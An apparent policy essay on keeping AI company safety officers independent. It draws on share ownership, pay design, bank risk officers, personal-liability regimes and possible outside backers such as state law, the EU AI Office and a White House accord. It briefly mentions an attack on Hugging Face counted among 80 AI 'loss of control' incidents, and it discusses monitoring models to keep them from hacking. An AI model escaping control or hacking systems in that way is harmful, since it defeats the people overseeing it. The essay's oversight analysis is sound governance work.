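A chief executive's threat of dismissal means much less to a billionaire co-founder than to an ordinary employee. Business Today's *Anthropic eyes historic listing* gives an offering price of $83, at which each founder's sale brought in about $280 million before fees. With that money, Kaplan will never need another salary. He also has one of seven votes on how the founders use their controlling share, so the chief executive needs his goodwill. He is in a much better position to refuse than a hired safety lead with a mortgage and four years of unvested stock.

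Kaplan's record is some evidence for this view. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model to only about 40 companies because of the model's hacking abilities. Kaplan publicly explained the danger in an interview with Fischer (2026), *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's New AI Model?*, while he owned billions of dollars of shares in Anthropic, which was losing sales because of the decision. Delay doesn't always cost shareholders money, either. On the day Amodei announced the training delay, the shares rose $14.57, which added about $3.5 billion to Kaplan's holding.

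The founders may also care less about their wealth than you would expect from its size, since Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all seven had pledged to give away 80% of it. But a founder who plans to give billions to charity may be even more reluctant to lose the money, because he can tell himself that the delay would hurt the people he meant to help.

Long-held shares make an owner careful up to a point, since a disaster would destroy their value. Suppose that postponing a release for a month would cut the share price by 2%, and that releasing now carries a 1% chance of a disaster that would halve it. Waiting would cost Kaplan about $509 million, and releasing would cost him about $127 million on average. If he considered only his shares, he would release the model whenever the chance of disaster was below 4%.

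Shares can't fall below zero, so even a disaster that wiped out the company would have to be at least 2% likely before waiting made financial sense for a shareholder. If that disaster also killed thousands of people, almost nobody would accept a 1.9% chance of it. Owning shares makes an officer careful about the company's losses, but most of the harm could fall on people who own no shares.

Bank chief executives' shares gave them the same reason to be careful before 2008. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz (2011) studied nearly 100 American banks and found no evidence that banks did better in the crisis when their chief executives had more of their wealth tied to the share price. Some evidence suggested that these banks did worse. The chief executives hadn't sold their shares beforehand, and they lost a great deal of money. Their stake in avoiding the danger didn't help, apparently because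 they did not see it.

An officer who is also a founder is hard to threaten, but his shares give him much the same view of a delay as the chief executive has. The share price matters less to a hired officer, and his boss matters much more. These two problems have to be solved separately, because removing one leaves the other in place.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best experimental evidence on paying checkers comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative on 473 plants over two years. They picked about half the plants at random and changed four things for them:

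- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee.
- Other engineers repeated some of the measurements to check them.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% did. Many of their readings fell just under the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also polluted less, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, presumably because they expected the regulator to act on honest reports.

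Because the plants were chosen at random, the new system almost certainly caused the improvement. But the four changes were largely introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from taking the choice and the payment away from the plants, and how much from knowing that someone might repeat the measurement.

The result applies best to the outside reviewers whom AI companies hire, because they want next year's contract, as Gujarat's auditors did. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by ruling out reviewers whose revenue depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies, but Anthropic still selects the reviewers, with the Trust's approval.

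The experiment is weaker evidence about a safety officer, who is an employee and may stay for years. It is also weak evidence about shares, since the auditors' conflict was about fees and future work. A second engineer can measure the same chimney again, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is safe. If repeat measurement caused much of the improvement in Gujarat, paying an AI safety officer from a central fund would achieve less than the headline result suggests.

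### Risk officers at banks

Banks had employed risk officers for years before the 2008 crisis, so researchers could compare them. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) scored just over 70 large American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was one of its five best-paid people, and was paid a lot relative to the chief executive. The score also covered how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

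Banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it, better returns, and lower tail risk, meaning smaller losses on the worst days. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with lower tail risk in the next.

Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) compared risk officers' reporting lines at some of the 372 banks in their sample. Between July 2007 and December 2008, banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had less negative share returns and a higher return on equity than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Standard measures of good governance, such as board independence, were mostly unrelated to performance or went with worse performance.

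Neither study was an experiment. A cautious bank may both avoid bad loans and give its risk officer a good salary and access to the board, in which case promoting the risk officer at a reckless bank would change little. Ellul and Yerramilli used statistical methods meant to address this possibility, but such methods can't rule it out. There were also few banks, and they all went through the same crisis.

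For an AI company, the finding about pay is the more surprising one. It suggests that an independent officer should be well paid, because pay relative to the chief executive's is a sign of standing. The finding about reporting lines supports having the officer report to the board. But both studies mostly measure what happened to the banks. A bank's risk officer has done the job by protecting shareholders from bad loans, whereas an AI safety officer also has to protect people outside the company. The studies can't show whether a well-paid officer who reports to the board would do that.

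### Leaving with and without the money

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, refused to sign and expected to lose about 85% of his family's net worth.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that allowed OpenAI to take back vested equity. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel theirs and released most of them from the promise not to criticise the company.

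The threat probably worked without OpenAI carrying it out. People who had signed kept quiet, and outsiders couldn't tell how many had something to say. It also worked because OpenAI's shares weren't publicly traded, so staff could sell only when the company arranged it. Anthropic's staff depended on the company in a similar way before its listing. In 2025 it let current and former staff with at least two years' service sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Listing the shares removes most of this control, since holders of ordinary shares can eventually sell them on the market.

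Anthropic now commits in its policy not to impose non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. Any non-disparagement clause in an agreement it offers must not prevent them from raising those concerns or from disclosing that the clause exists. This policy would have ruled out OpenAI's old agreement. It protects an officer's freedom to speak after leaving, but the officer still gives up any unvested shares.

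Some people give up their equity anyway. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, before his equity vested, according to NDTV. He warned that Anthropic and OpenAI were heading straight for self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. The Greek news site MyPortal reported that he also said some of his colleagues believed AI could threaten humanity by the end of the decade.

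If he is right about those colleagues, they stayed. They may think they can do more good from inside, and some may be waiting for their shares. Coxon's case shows that the money doesn't stop everyone, but a company can't staff a safety office assuming that every officer will act as he did. Resigning is also much weaker than refusing to approve a model, because the company can go ahead with the model after the person leaves.

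### Paying an officer differently

The simplest remedy is to pay the officer entirely in cash, at a level that reflects the job's standing. Matching Amodei's $17.96 million package would cost about 0.02% of the $81 billion Anthropic raised in November. Recruiting would be harder than finding the money. Anthropic's shares rose sixfold between February and November 2026, and an officer without any would have missed a large gain. Some good candidates would decline, though those who accepted would probably care more about the work.

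Bank regulators have dealt with this problem for longer. In 2009 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial rules, set the principle that risk and control staff should be paid independently of the businesses they oversee. EU law also requires this, and makes the remuneration committee of a bank's board directly oversee the pay of senior risk and compliance officers. European supervisors also expect most of a control officer's pay to be fixed.

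European banking rules don't ban paying staff in shares. Senior staff at larger banks generally receive at least half of any variable pay in shares or similar instruments, and part of it is deferred for years, during which the bank can reduce it. This is tolerable at a bank with dozens of businesses, because a risk officer who stops one bad trade barely moves the share price. An AI company may depend on one family of models, so its shares are close to a bonus tied to the models the safety officer is checking. Copying the bank rules unchanged would therefore leave most of the conflict of interest in place.

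**Divestment** would remove the conflict for someone who already owns shares. It is practical for a hired officer with a few million dollars in shares, but probably not for a founder, because selling a $25 billion stake would bring a combined federal and California tax bill of roughly $9 billion and might alarm other investors. US government officials who must sell assets can apply to defer the tax if they reinvest in Treasury bonds or diversified funds. Congress would have to extend that relief before a private safety officer could use it.

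**A blind trust**, in which an independent trustee manages the assets without telling the owner what it holds, is a poor substitute for divestment. An officer who puts Anthropic shares into the trust knows they are there until the trustee sells them. For this reason, US government ethics rules treat an official as still having an interest in the original assets until they are sold. A trust with an order to sell everything within six months would work better, but it would only be a slower form of divestment.

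**Pay set by outsiders** addresses the boss's influence but does little about the conflict of interest that shares create. Anthropic already has a compensation committee made up entirely of independent directors, according to Financial Express. These directors are independent of management, but they still have a stake in the share price. Narasimhan, who chairs the committee, owns $18.7 million of the stock, and under the company's new policy ordinary outside directors will receive $325,000 a year in shares and $100,000 in cash. The Long-Term Benefit Trust would be a better body to set the officer's pay because its trustees own no shares. It could fix the amount for the whole term, as the Naval Reactors order does for a civilian director, so that nobody could use annual pay changes to reward or punish the officer.

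**Guaranteed pay after removal** would make dismissal less frightening. Anthropic already offers a version to Rao. If the company dismisses him without cause, or he leaves for good reason, he gets 12 months' salary (currently $1.25 million), health cover and some additional vesting. A safety officer would need more than a year's pay if dismissal also cost them tens of millions in unvested stock. The company could pay out the rest of the term in cash, without requiring the officer to promise silence. The guarantee is worth much less if the chief executive decides what counts as "cause", so the body that sets the pay would also have to define it. However, a large payment might tempt an officer who is tired of arguing to take it and leave.

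**Limits on later employment** are the least promising. A senior examiner of a large US bank may not take a paid job there for a year after leaving the regulator. An AI company could similarly bar its safety officer from moving into a product job, which would remove the hope of promotion by the people the officer checks. Stopping the officer from joining a rival is harder because California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, generally refuses to enforce agreements not to work for a competitor. Such a ban might also backfire, because an officer who couldn't work elsewhere would have even more reason to keep the present employer happy.

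The Navy mostly avoids this problem by making the job the last one in a long naval career. McKee retired from it at 59. The Week gives Kaplan's age as 42 and McCandlish's as 36. A hired officer of similar age would finish an eight-year term at 50 or younger, and would probably look for another job in the same small industry.

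## Does making one person legally responsible strengthen that person's hand?

Legal responsibility seems to strengthen an officer when the company can't go ahead without that officer's signature. An officer who can only advise gains much less from it, and may become the person everyone else blames. No AI law in force appears to make a safety officer personally liable, so the evidence comes from banks, drug factories, hospitals and corporate security teams.

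### A reason to refuse, or somebody to blame

Pay and promotion give an officer reasons to approve a launch, and personal liability could give a reason to refuse. Suppose the launch executive wants a signature by Friday and the test results are unclear. If signing carelessly could get the officer barred from the industry, the officer has something to lose by signing as well as by refusing. The officer can also tell the boss "I'm not allowed to sign this", which is easier to say than "I think you're wrong", and a boss who keeps pushing is then asking an employee to break the law.

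The same liability can work against the officer. If executives can launch over the officer's objection, the officer takes the blame for their decision. The officer may then write memos to use as a defense in court instead of trying to stop launches, or may avoid putting concerns in writing at all. Good candidates may turn the job down.

### Britain's senior managers

After the 2008 crisis, a British parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It concluded in 2013 that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The Senior Managers and Certification Regime followed in March 2016. Banks must give each top executive, including the chief risk officer, a written statement of responsibilities. These executives must take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under control and within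 the rules, and regulators can fine or ban those who don't.

Parliament had first passed a tougher version, in which a manager whose area broke a rule would have had to prove that they had taken reasonable steps. The government dropped that requirement before it took effect, so the regulator has to prove that the manager did not take those steps. Neither version gave a risk officer a veto.

The most useful enforcement case for an AI company concerns TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers. In April 2018 it moved their accounts to a new computer system built by SABIS, a sister company. The system failed almost at once, all of TSB's branches had problems, and the bank did not return to normal until December. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £116,600, of which he paid £81,620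 because he settled early.

The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) describes Abarca as "instrumental" in postponing the move the previous September. Seven months later he assured the board that SABIS was ready. He relied on a letter SABIS had sent two weeks before the move, when some tests were unfinished. The letter referred to confirmations from SABIS's suppliers, some of which were closer to statements of good intention than of fact. Abarca gave the letter one paragraph in his own attestation, and the board's papers left the letter out. The PRA faulted him for not checking whether SABIS had questioned its suppliers' promises.

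The same man, under the same liability, therefore helped delay the project once and vouched for it once. Liability may have encouraged the delay, but it didn't make him check the letter. An AI safety officer would make a similar mistake by signing because the testing team expects the last results to be fine.

Abarca wasn't a pure scapegoat, since he designed and managed the migration. The bank paid £48.65 million in fines, almost 600 times as much as he did, but no other TSB executive appears to have been fined. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* pointed out that the findings concerned his own assurance to the board, which left open whether a manager could also be liable for the conduct of staff.

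A fine of this size gives an officer very little reason to refuse. If a launch has a one in a hundred chance of ending in a fine like Abarca's, the expected cost of signing is about £816. An officer who refuses could lose their job. A ban from the industry or a public finding of carelessness probably matters much more than the money.

Regulators have punished dishonesty more heavily than poor judgement. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices conduct in finance, banned Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, over a letter that gave an inaccurate account of his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. The tribunal upheld the ban but cut his fine from £1.8 million to £1.1 million, according to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban*. It is easier to prove that a letter is false than that a judgement about risk is unreasonable, and most of an AI safety officer's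 decisions would be judgements about risk.

### Whether the British regime changed behaviour

In the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), 94% of the senior managers who responded and 96% of firms said the industry's behaviour had improved. The PRA advised caution about these results because it was surveying firms it supervises. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, noted that the survey reached fewer than 10% of the firms concerned.

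A separate survey of bank staff by the Banking Standards Board is somewhat better evidence, because the board isn't a regulator. In 2016, 58% agreed that their senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong. By 2019, 66% agreed, although the group surveyed had widened.

Formal discipline was rare. In about four and a half years, firms sent the PRA 16 reports of disciplinary action against senior managers for breaking the conduct rules, out of roughly 7,850 senior posts. The PRA called the number modest. Managers may have behaved well, or firms may have avoided reporting them.

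None of these figures shows whether risk officers refused more often. The nearest evidence is the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report*, based on interviews with 45 people at 15 firms, trade associations and regulators. In a later summary, the FCA said many firms were trying to build a culture in which staff could challenge decisions and take concerns higher. That is encouraging, but a firm can try to build such a culture without anyone stopping a deal.

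Liability seems mostly not to have deterred good candidates already in banking. Most firms told the PRA that they could still recruit people with the skills they needed. Some found it harder to hire from information technology and digital services, partly because those people were in demand everywhere. An AI company would be hiring from much the same group.

Ten years into the regime, ministers and regulators want to halve its administrative burden. The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) made a first round of changes, most of which took effect on 24 April 2026. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out a second round that needs an Act of Parliament. Firms would no longer have a statutory duty to certify less senior staff every year, which several had complained was a formality. They could also appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulator instead of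 waiting for approval. Senior managers would keep their personal duties and liability.

### When the company needs the signature

British bank managers have a duty but no special power, while European drug law gives one person both. A manufacturer in the EU can't sell a batch of medicine until a Qualified Person has certified that its production and testing met the law and the terms of the product's authorisation. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) gives detailed guidance on this certification. The Qualified Person must have specified qualifications and experience, and the company needs one to keep its manufacturing licence.

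According to *What are the Tasks and Functions of the Qualified Person (QP)?*, other staff can run the tests, but the Qualified Person must personally make sure that the licence permits certification, that any national requirements are met, and that the certification is recorded in a register. The register must stay available to inspectors for at least five years. If a sterility result is missing, the batch stays at the factory, and the Qualified Person doesn't have to persuade the factory manager to hold it, even if a lorry is waiting.

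*Manufacture and Importation*, the relevant part of the EU's medicines directive, requires member states to enforce these duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct. It also lets them suspend a Qualified Person as soon as disciplinary proceedings begin. The risk of suspension gives the Qualified Person a strong argument against a manager who wants to rush.

The Qualified Person is less independent than this suggests. In 2011, the consultancy NSF-DBA reported that officials planning to revise Annex 16 had excluded the Qualified Person's independence from the head of production from the revision's scope. The directive doesn't protect the Qualified Person against dismissal either. But a replacement would check the batch against the same written specification and find the same test result missing. An AI officer has no such specification, so a replacement could look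 at the same results and honestly disagree with their predecessor.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Authority and responsibilities for the radiation protection program* requires an American hospital licensed to use radioactive materials to appoint a Radiation Safety Officer, who agrees in writing to be responsible for the program. In return, management must give the officer "sufficient authority, organizational freedom, time, resources, and management prerogative" to find problems, start corrections, stop unsafe operations and check that the corrections worked. A hospital that gives the officer too few staff or ignores a stop order breaks the rule itself.

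FindLaw's *Radiation Safety Officer for industrial radiography* reproduces a similar rule for companies that X-ray welds and pipes. Their officer can take control of corrective action and stop work. The Commission also forbids employers to punish a worker for refusing to do something unlawful, if the worker has told the employer why it is unlawful. The hospital remains responsible for its licence, so appointing an officer doesn't relieve management of responsibility. The radiation safety officer is the best match among these regimes for an AI safety officer, although a hospital loses much less by postponing a scan than an AI company does by postponing a model.

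### Sarbanes-Oxley at HealthSouth

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify every quarterly and annual report. They must state that they know of no material falsehood in the report and have evaluated the controls that produced its numbers. Knowingly certifying a false report carries up to ten years in prison, and doing so wilfully carries up to 20. A finance chief who refuses to sign can make the report late, which may put the company in breach of its stock exchange's rules and its loan agreements.

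HealthSouth, an American hospital company, had been inflating its profits for years when the certification rule took effect. Its finance chief, Weston Smith, later said he at first refused to certify the accounts in August 2002. His boss, Richard Scrushy, persuaded him to sign. The following March, Smith went to prosecutors, and the fraud became public.

The threat of prison did make Smith refuse, but he gave in after a conversation with his boss, Scrushy. Smith was part of the fraud, so an honest officer might have held out longer. Smith and four other former finance chiefs pleaded guilty. A jury acquitted Scrushy of the fraud in 2005, though a civil court later ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. Several of the people below him went to prison for a scheme they said he had directed.

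### Making the boss liable

The responsible corporate officer doctrine, an older American rule, applies to people higher in a company. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, warned him by letter, and found more when they came back. Park said he had passed the matter to subordinates he trusted. A jury convicted him anyway, and the judge fined him $250.

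In *United States v. Park* (1975) the Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction. Prosecutors had to prove that his position gave him the authority and responsibility to prevent or correct the problem and that he had failed to do so, but not that he had meant to break the law. A defendant could answer that he had been "powerless" to prevent the problem. Two egg producers, Austin and Peter DeCoster, received heavier penalties than Park, three months in jail each, after a salmonella outbreak in 2010.

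Liability depends on a person's power, so a safety officer who could only recommend might escape it, while a chief executive who overruled the advice would not. That could still strengthen the safety officer, because the chief executive would have a personal reason to listen. But the doctrine applies only to some American laws, mainly those on food, drugs and the environment, and many lawyers think it unfair to jail people who didn't intend any harm.

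### The warning from security officers

Corporate security chiefs resemble AI safety officers more closely than pharmacists do. Security chiefs judge uncertain technical risks, often without the power to stop a product, and most of their jobs are new.

Joe Sullivan was Uber's chief security officer in 2016 when hackers copied data on about 57 million riders and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach. Sullivan's team paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. In October 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the Commission and concealing a crime. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025. Messages shown at the trial suggested that Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, knew about the payment, but prosecutors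 never charged him.

Sullivan was prosecuted for the cover-up, so his case is no reason to fear punishment for an honest mistake. The SolarWinds case is more worrying. Hackers linked to Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in the company's software, which SolarWinds then sent to thousands of customers. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security.

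Some of the Commission's evidence came from Brown's own warnings. In 2018 he had told colleagues that the company's critical assets were very vulnerable, and the Commission contrasted such warnings with the reassuring statement on the company's website. A judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024, leaving only the claims about that statement. The Commission dropped those claims in November 2025.

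Brown paid no penalty, but he spent two years as a defendant. An AI safety officer who read the complaint might decide to raise the next worry by telephone instead of in writing. Boards and investigators would then lose the written warnings they depend on. The law has to punish a security chief who tells colleagues the truth and the public something false, without making honest memos dangerous to write.

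### The regimes compared

| Regime | What the person answers for | Power that comes with the duty | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK senior manager | Reasonable steps in their part of the bank | Whatever the bank gives the post | Fine or ban |
| EU Qualified Person | Each batch meets the law and its authorisation | Concurrence: no certificate, no sale | Suspension or professional discipline; national law may add more |
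| US hospital Radiation Safety Officer | Carrying out the radiation protection program | Stop, which management must support | Action mainly against the hospital |
| Sarbanes-Oxley certifiers | Accuracy of reports, as far as they know, and controls | Can refuse to sign | Prison for knowingly false certificates |
| Responsible corporate officer | Violations they had the power to prevent | The authority they already hold | Fine or jail, even without intent |
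| Company security chief | No special statutory duty in the Uber and SolarWinds cases | Often advice only | General laws on fraud and obstruction |

### What AI laws require of individuals

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The duties and the fines fall on the company. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, described an early dispute over whether a company had followed its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with High cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods, and that its Safety Advisory Group had judged that this model could not. It admitted that the framework's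 wording was ambiguous.

Before the release, a Qualified Person for AI would have had to sign a statement that the model fell outside the rule. SB 53 did not require anyone to sign such a statement, and if that interpretation was wrong, OpenAI would pay the penalty.

SB 53 does help safety staff in another way. If employees who work on the risk of critical incidents report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the authorities or to managers, the law forbids the developer to punish them for it. This protects an officer who reports a danger but doesn't clearly protect one who withholds a signature. California's general labour law protects workers who refuse to break the law, but it may not cover that officer, because releasing a dangerous model may be legal.

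New York came closer to naming a responsible person. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have required each developer's safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, but it set penalties for the company and none for those personnel. The state has since rewritten the act to follow California's approach. The new version takes effect in January 2027 and places its main duties on developers. Illinois's SB 315 also appears to be aimed at developers.

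The EU AI Act puts its duties on "providers", meaning the companies that develop the models or put them on the market. Its voluntary code asks them to assign responsibility to executives, but the company answers to the European Commission. One exception is the authorised representative, whom a provider of general-purpose models based outside the EU must appoint. A representative who has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act must resign and tell the Commission's AI Office why. This resembles a forced and public resignation more than a veto, because resigning doesn't stop a training run. The representative is also usually a firm rather than an individual.

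These laws don't name a responsible officer, but an AI safety officer can still be prosecuted or sued. Prosecutors charged Sullivan under ordinary criminal law, and the Securities and Exchange Commission sued Brown under securities law. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so a misleading statement about the safety of its models could now lead to a securities case too. Its safety officer has some of the legal exposure of a security chief, but no statute gives the officer any power in return.

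*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force, because American courts can find a company negligent for ignoring a reasonable practice even if its whole industry does too. It cites a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio, at a time when tugs commonly lacked one. An officer could use this argument in a meeting, since "our rivals do the same" may not persuade a judge. But the threat is to the company's money, which executives may already be willing to risk.

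### When liability appears to help

**Authority has to match the duty.** Nobody should be held responsible for a release they couldn't have stopped. The Qualified Person and the Radiation Safety Officer come closest to having authority that matches their duty. That authority has to include the means to check, because a signature based on someone else's assurances, as Abarca's was, is worth little. If a chief executive can overrule the officer, the chief executive should have to sign the decision and accept liability for it. Otherwise a company could keep an officer mainly to absorb the blame.

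**Reasonable decisions need a defence.** If a regulator could punish an officer for any bad outcome, a sensible officer would refuse almost everything or never take the job. Britain avoids this by requiring the regulator to prove that the officer failed to take reasonable steps. For AI, the regulator would have to judge mostly how the officer decided, since there is little agreement on what counts as safe. It could ask which results the officer read, what the officer asked for and didn't get, and who disagreed. Written doubts should count in the officer's favour, so that an officer in Brown's position would want to write them down.

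A defence can also be too easy to establish. If extensive paperwork is enough, officers will produce it and sign. Abarca had a letter and an attestation, and the case against him depended on the regulator's willingness to ask whether anyone had tested the claims in them.

**The officer must be protected from being fired for refusing.** Without this protection, liability only adds a second threat to the boss's, which is more immediate. Smith risked prison if he signed and retaliation from Scrushy if he refused, and he signed. American nuclear rules protect workers who refuse to do something unlawful. An AI officer would need protection for any refusal made in good faith, even one that later proves too cautious, because people often disagree about whether a launch was dangerous.

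Laws against retaliation also work slowly. A dismissed officer can sue and may win back pay two years later, by which time the company has released the model and probably its successor. A rule that blocks a dismissal until someone outside management approves it would help the officer and the public more than damages afterwards.

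## What could stand in for the state that backs Naval Reactors?

No existing body could stand in for the state alone. Attorneys general, the EU's AI Office, insurers and evaluators working inside the companies can each do part of what the state does for the director of Naval Reactors, but none protects an AI safety officer from dismissal. American nuclear utilities built the closest thing to a substitute after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and it worked partly because a federal regulator could shut down their plants.

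### What a backer has to do

A backer has to find out when the officer and the company disagree, stop the company from removing the officer over it, and enforce the officer's ruling.

The state does all of this for Naval Reactors fairly easily, because it owns the ships and employs both sides. The director can take a dispute straight to either Secretary, and both must agree before anyone can end the director's term early. A captain who runs a reactor outside its limits is disobeying the Navy, which can take away his command without going to court.

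An AI company owns its models and employs its safety officer, so an outsider starts with none of these powers. Suppose the officer refuses on Monday to approve a model, and the chief executive decides to replace the officer and release the model on Friday. A backer would have to learn of this and have some legal means to act before then.

### Attorneys general

A state attorney general can enforce an agreement, and California can go to court over the one that protects OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. But the state would have to know that something was wrong, and the agreement seems to require a warning only when OpenAI wants to change the committee's authority, not when executives and the committee disagree about a model.

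California sued OpenAI four months after the attack on Hugging Face. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If his count is right, the state stepped in very late.

The lawsuit could still produce something useful if OpenAI settles. An American regulator has already used an enforceable order to protect a technology company's officers from removal. In 2019 Facebook settled a privacy case with the Federal Trade Commission for $5 billion and accepted a 20-year order. Under that order, an independent committee of Facebook's board approves the company's privacy compliance officers, and only that committee, not Mark Zuckerberg, can remove them.

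But the Commission got those terms only because it accused Facebook of breaking an earlier order. In 2023 it accused the company, by then called Meta, of not fully complying with the new one. Anthropic has no comparable agreement with any state.

### State and European law

Americans for Responsible Innovation counts three states with laws on frontier safety frameworks. Of these, California's SB 53 does the most to expose a dispute. A large developer must give staff an anonymous way to report dangers and pass those reports to its directors at least every quarter. It must also regularly send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models to the state's emergency services office. An employee who suffers retaliation can ask for a preliminary injunction, which could in principle reinstate a dismissed officer before the case ends.

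The penalty is weak, though. The attorney general can seek at most $1 million per violation, about a thousandth of one percent of what Anthropic raised in November. New York's RAISE Act will give oversight to a new office in the department that supervises the state's banks. The office should bring in people who know how to examine a company, but its fines are similarly small. Illinois appears to go further by requiring outside audits. None of the three laws seems to let an official halt a model.

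The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can order a company to restrict a model on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

An officer could use this threat in an argument over a release, because a company won't want to lose European customers. It would be much less useful in one over a training run in Texas or a hazardous test in San Francisco, since there is nothing to withdraw from the market. The EU's protections for whistleblowers mainly help people who work in Europe.

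### What a federal law might add

The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation comes closest to filling the state's whole role. A company would have to name an officer responsible for its safety framework if it had trained, or started training, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and had spent $100 million on training in the past year. A standing team of federal examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's teams at the largest banks, would inspect the company's safety practices. A whistleblower's report could trigger a special examination.

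Senior federal officials could also halt development, internal use or release in an emergency. Their order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

In the Monday-to-Friday dispute, an examiner who already knew the officer could hear about it on Tuesday, and an order issued on Thursday could keep the model off the market until Sunday. The government would have to go to court by then, and the judge might well lift the order, because a worried officer often has unexplained test results but no proof of imminent harm.

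The blueprint's rules on stopping may help the officer more. Companies would have to write their own stopping conditions into their frameworks, and development or deployment should halt during any dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate. The blueprint doesn't specify who can raise such a dispute. If the officer could, federal law would back something very close to a concurrence right. The officer would still need protection from dismissal, and the blueprint offers only a general protection for whistleblowers.

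Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a different plan in July 2026. He wants a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokerage firms fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Companies would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of deploying them in the US. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, report that within days the White House was reviewing a proposal of this kind.

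A gate at release, like a release veto, would have missed the Hugging Face attack. Nguyen and colleagues worry instead that companies would pay for their own evaluators, as bond issuers paid the credit-rating agencies before 2008. They propose funding the standards with money from outside the industry and tying the companies' multiyear funding to guaranteed access, including to internal systems, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either one.

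Anthropic has drafted legislation that would let a court order a company to hold a model back. In his November essay, Amodei lists five elements a law should contain, including embedded evaluators and "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. None of these plans is law. A company that writes a bill usually finds it easy to comply with, but a court order would at least come from someone the chief executive can't fire.

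### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models in training and deployment, and keeps them from hacking into systems.
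- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes what doesn't.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent board committee receives reports from the internal team and the outsiders.

The accord could help a safety officer who leads the internal team, because it gives that team a route to the board, but it offers very little beyond the company. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. No federal official has to receive the reports. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", which implies that nobody can enforce it.

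In October Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due around the start of February 2027.

### Embedded evaluators

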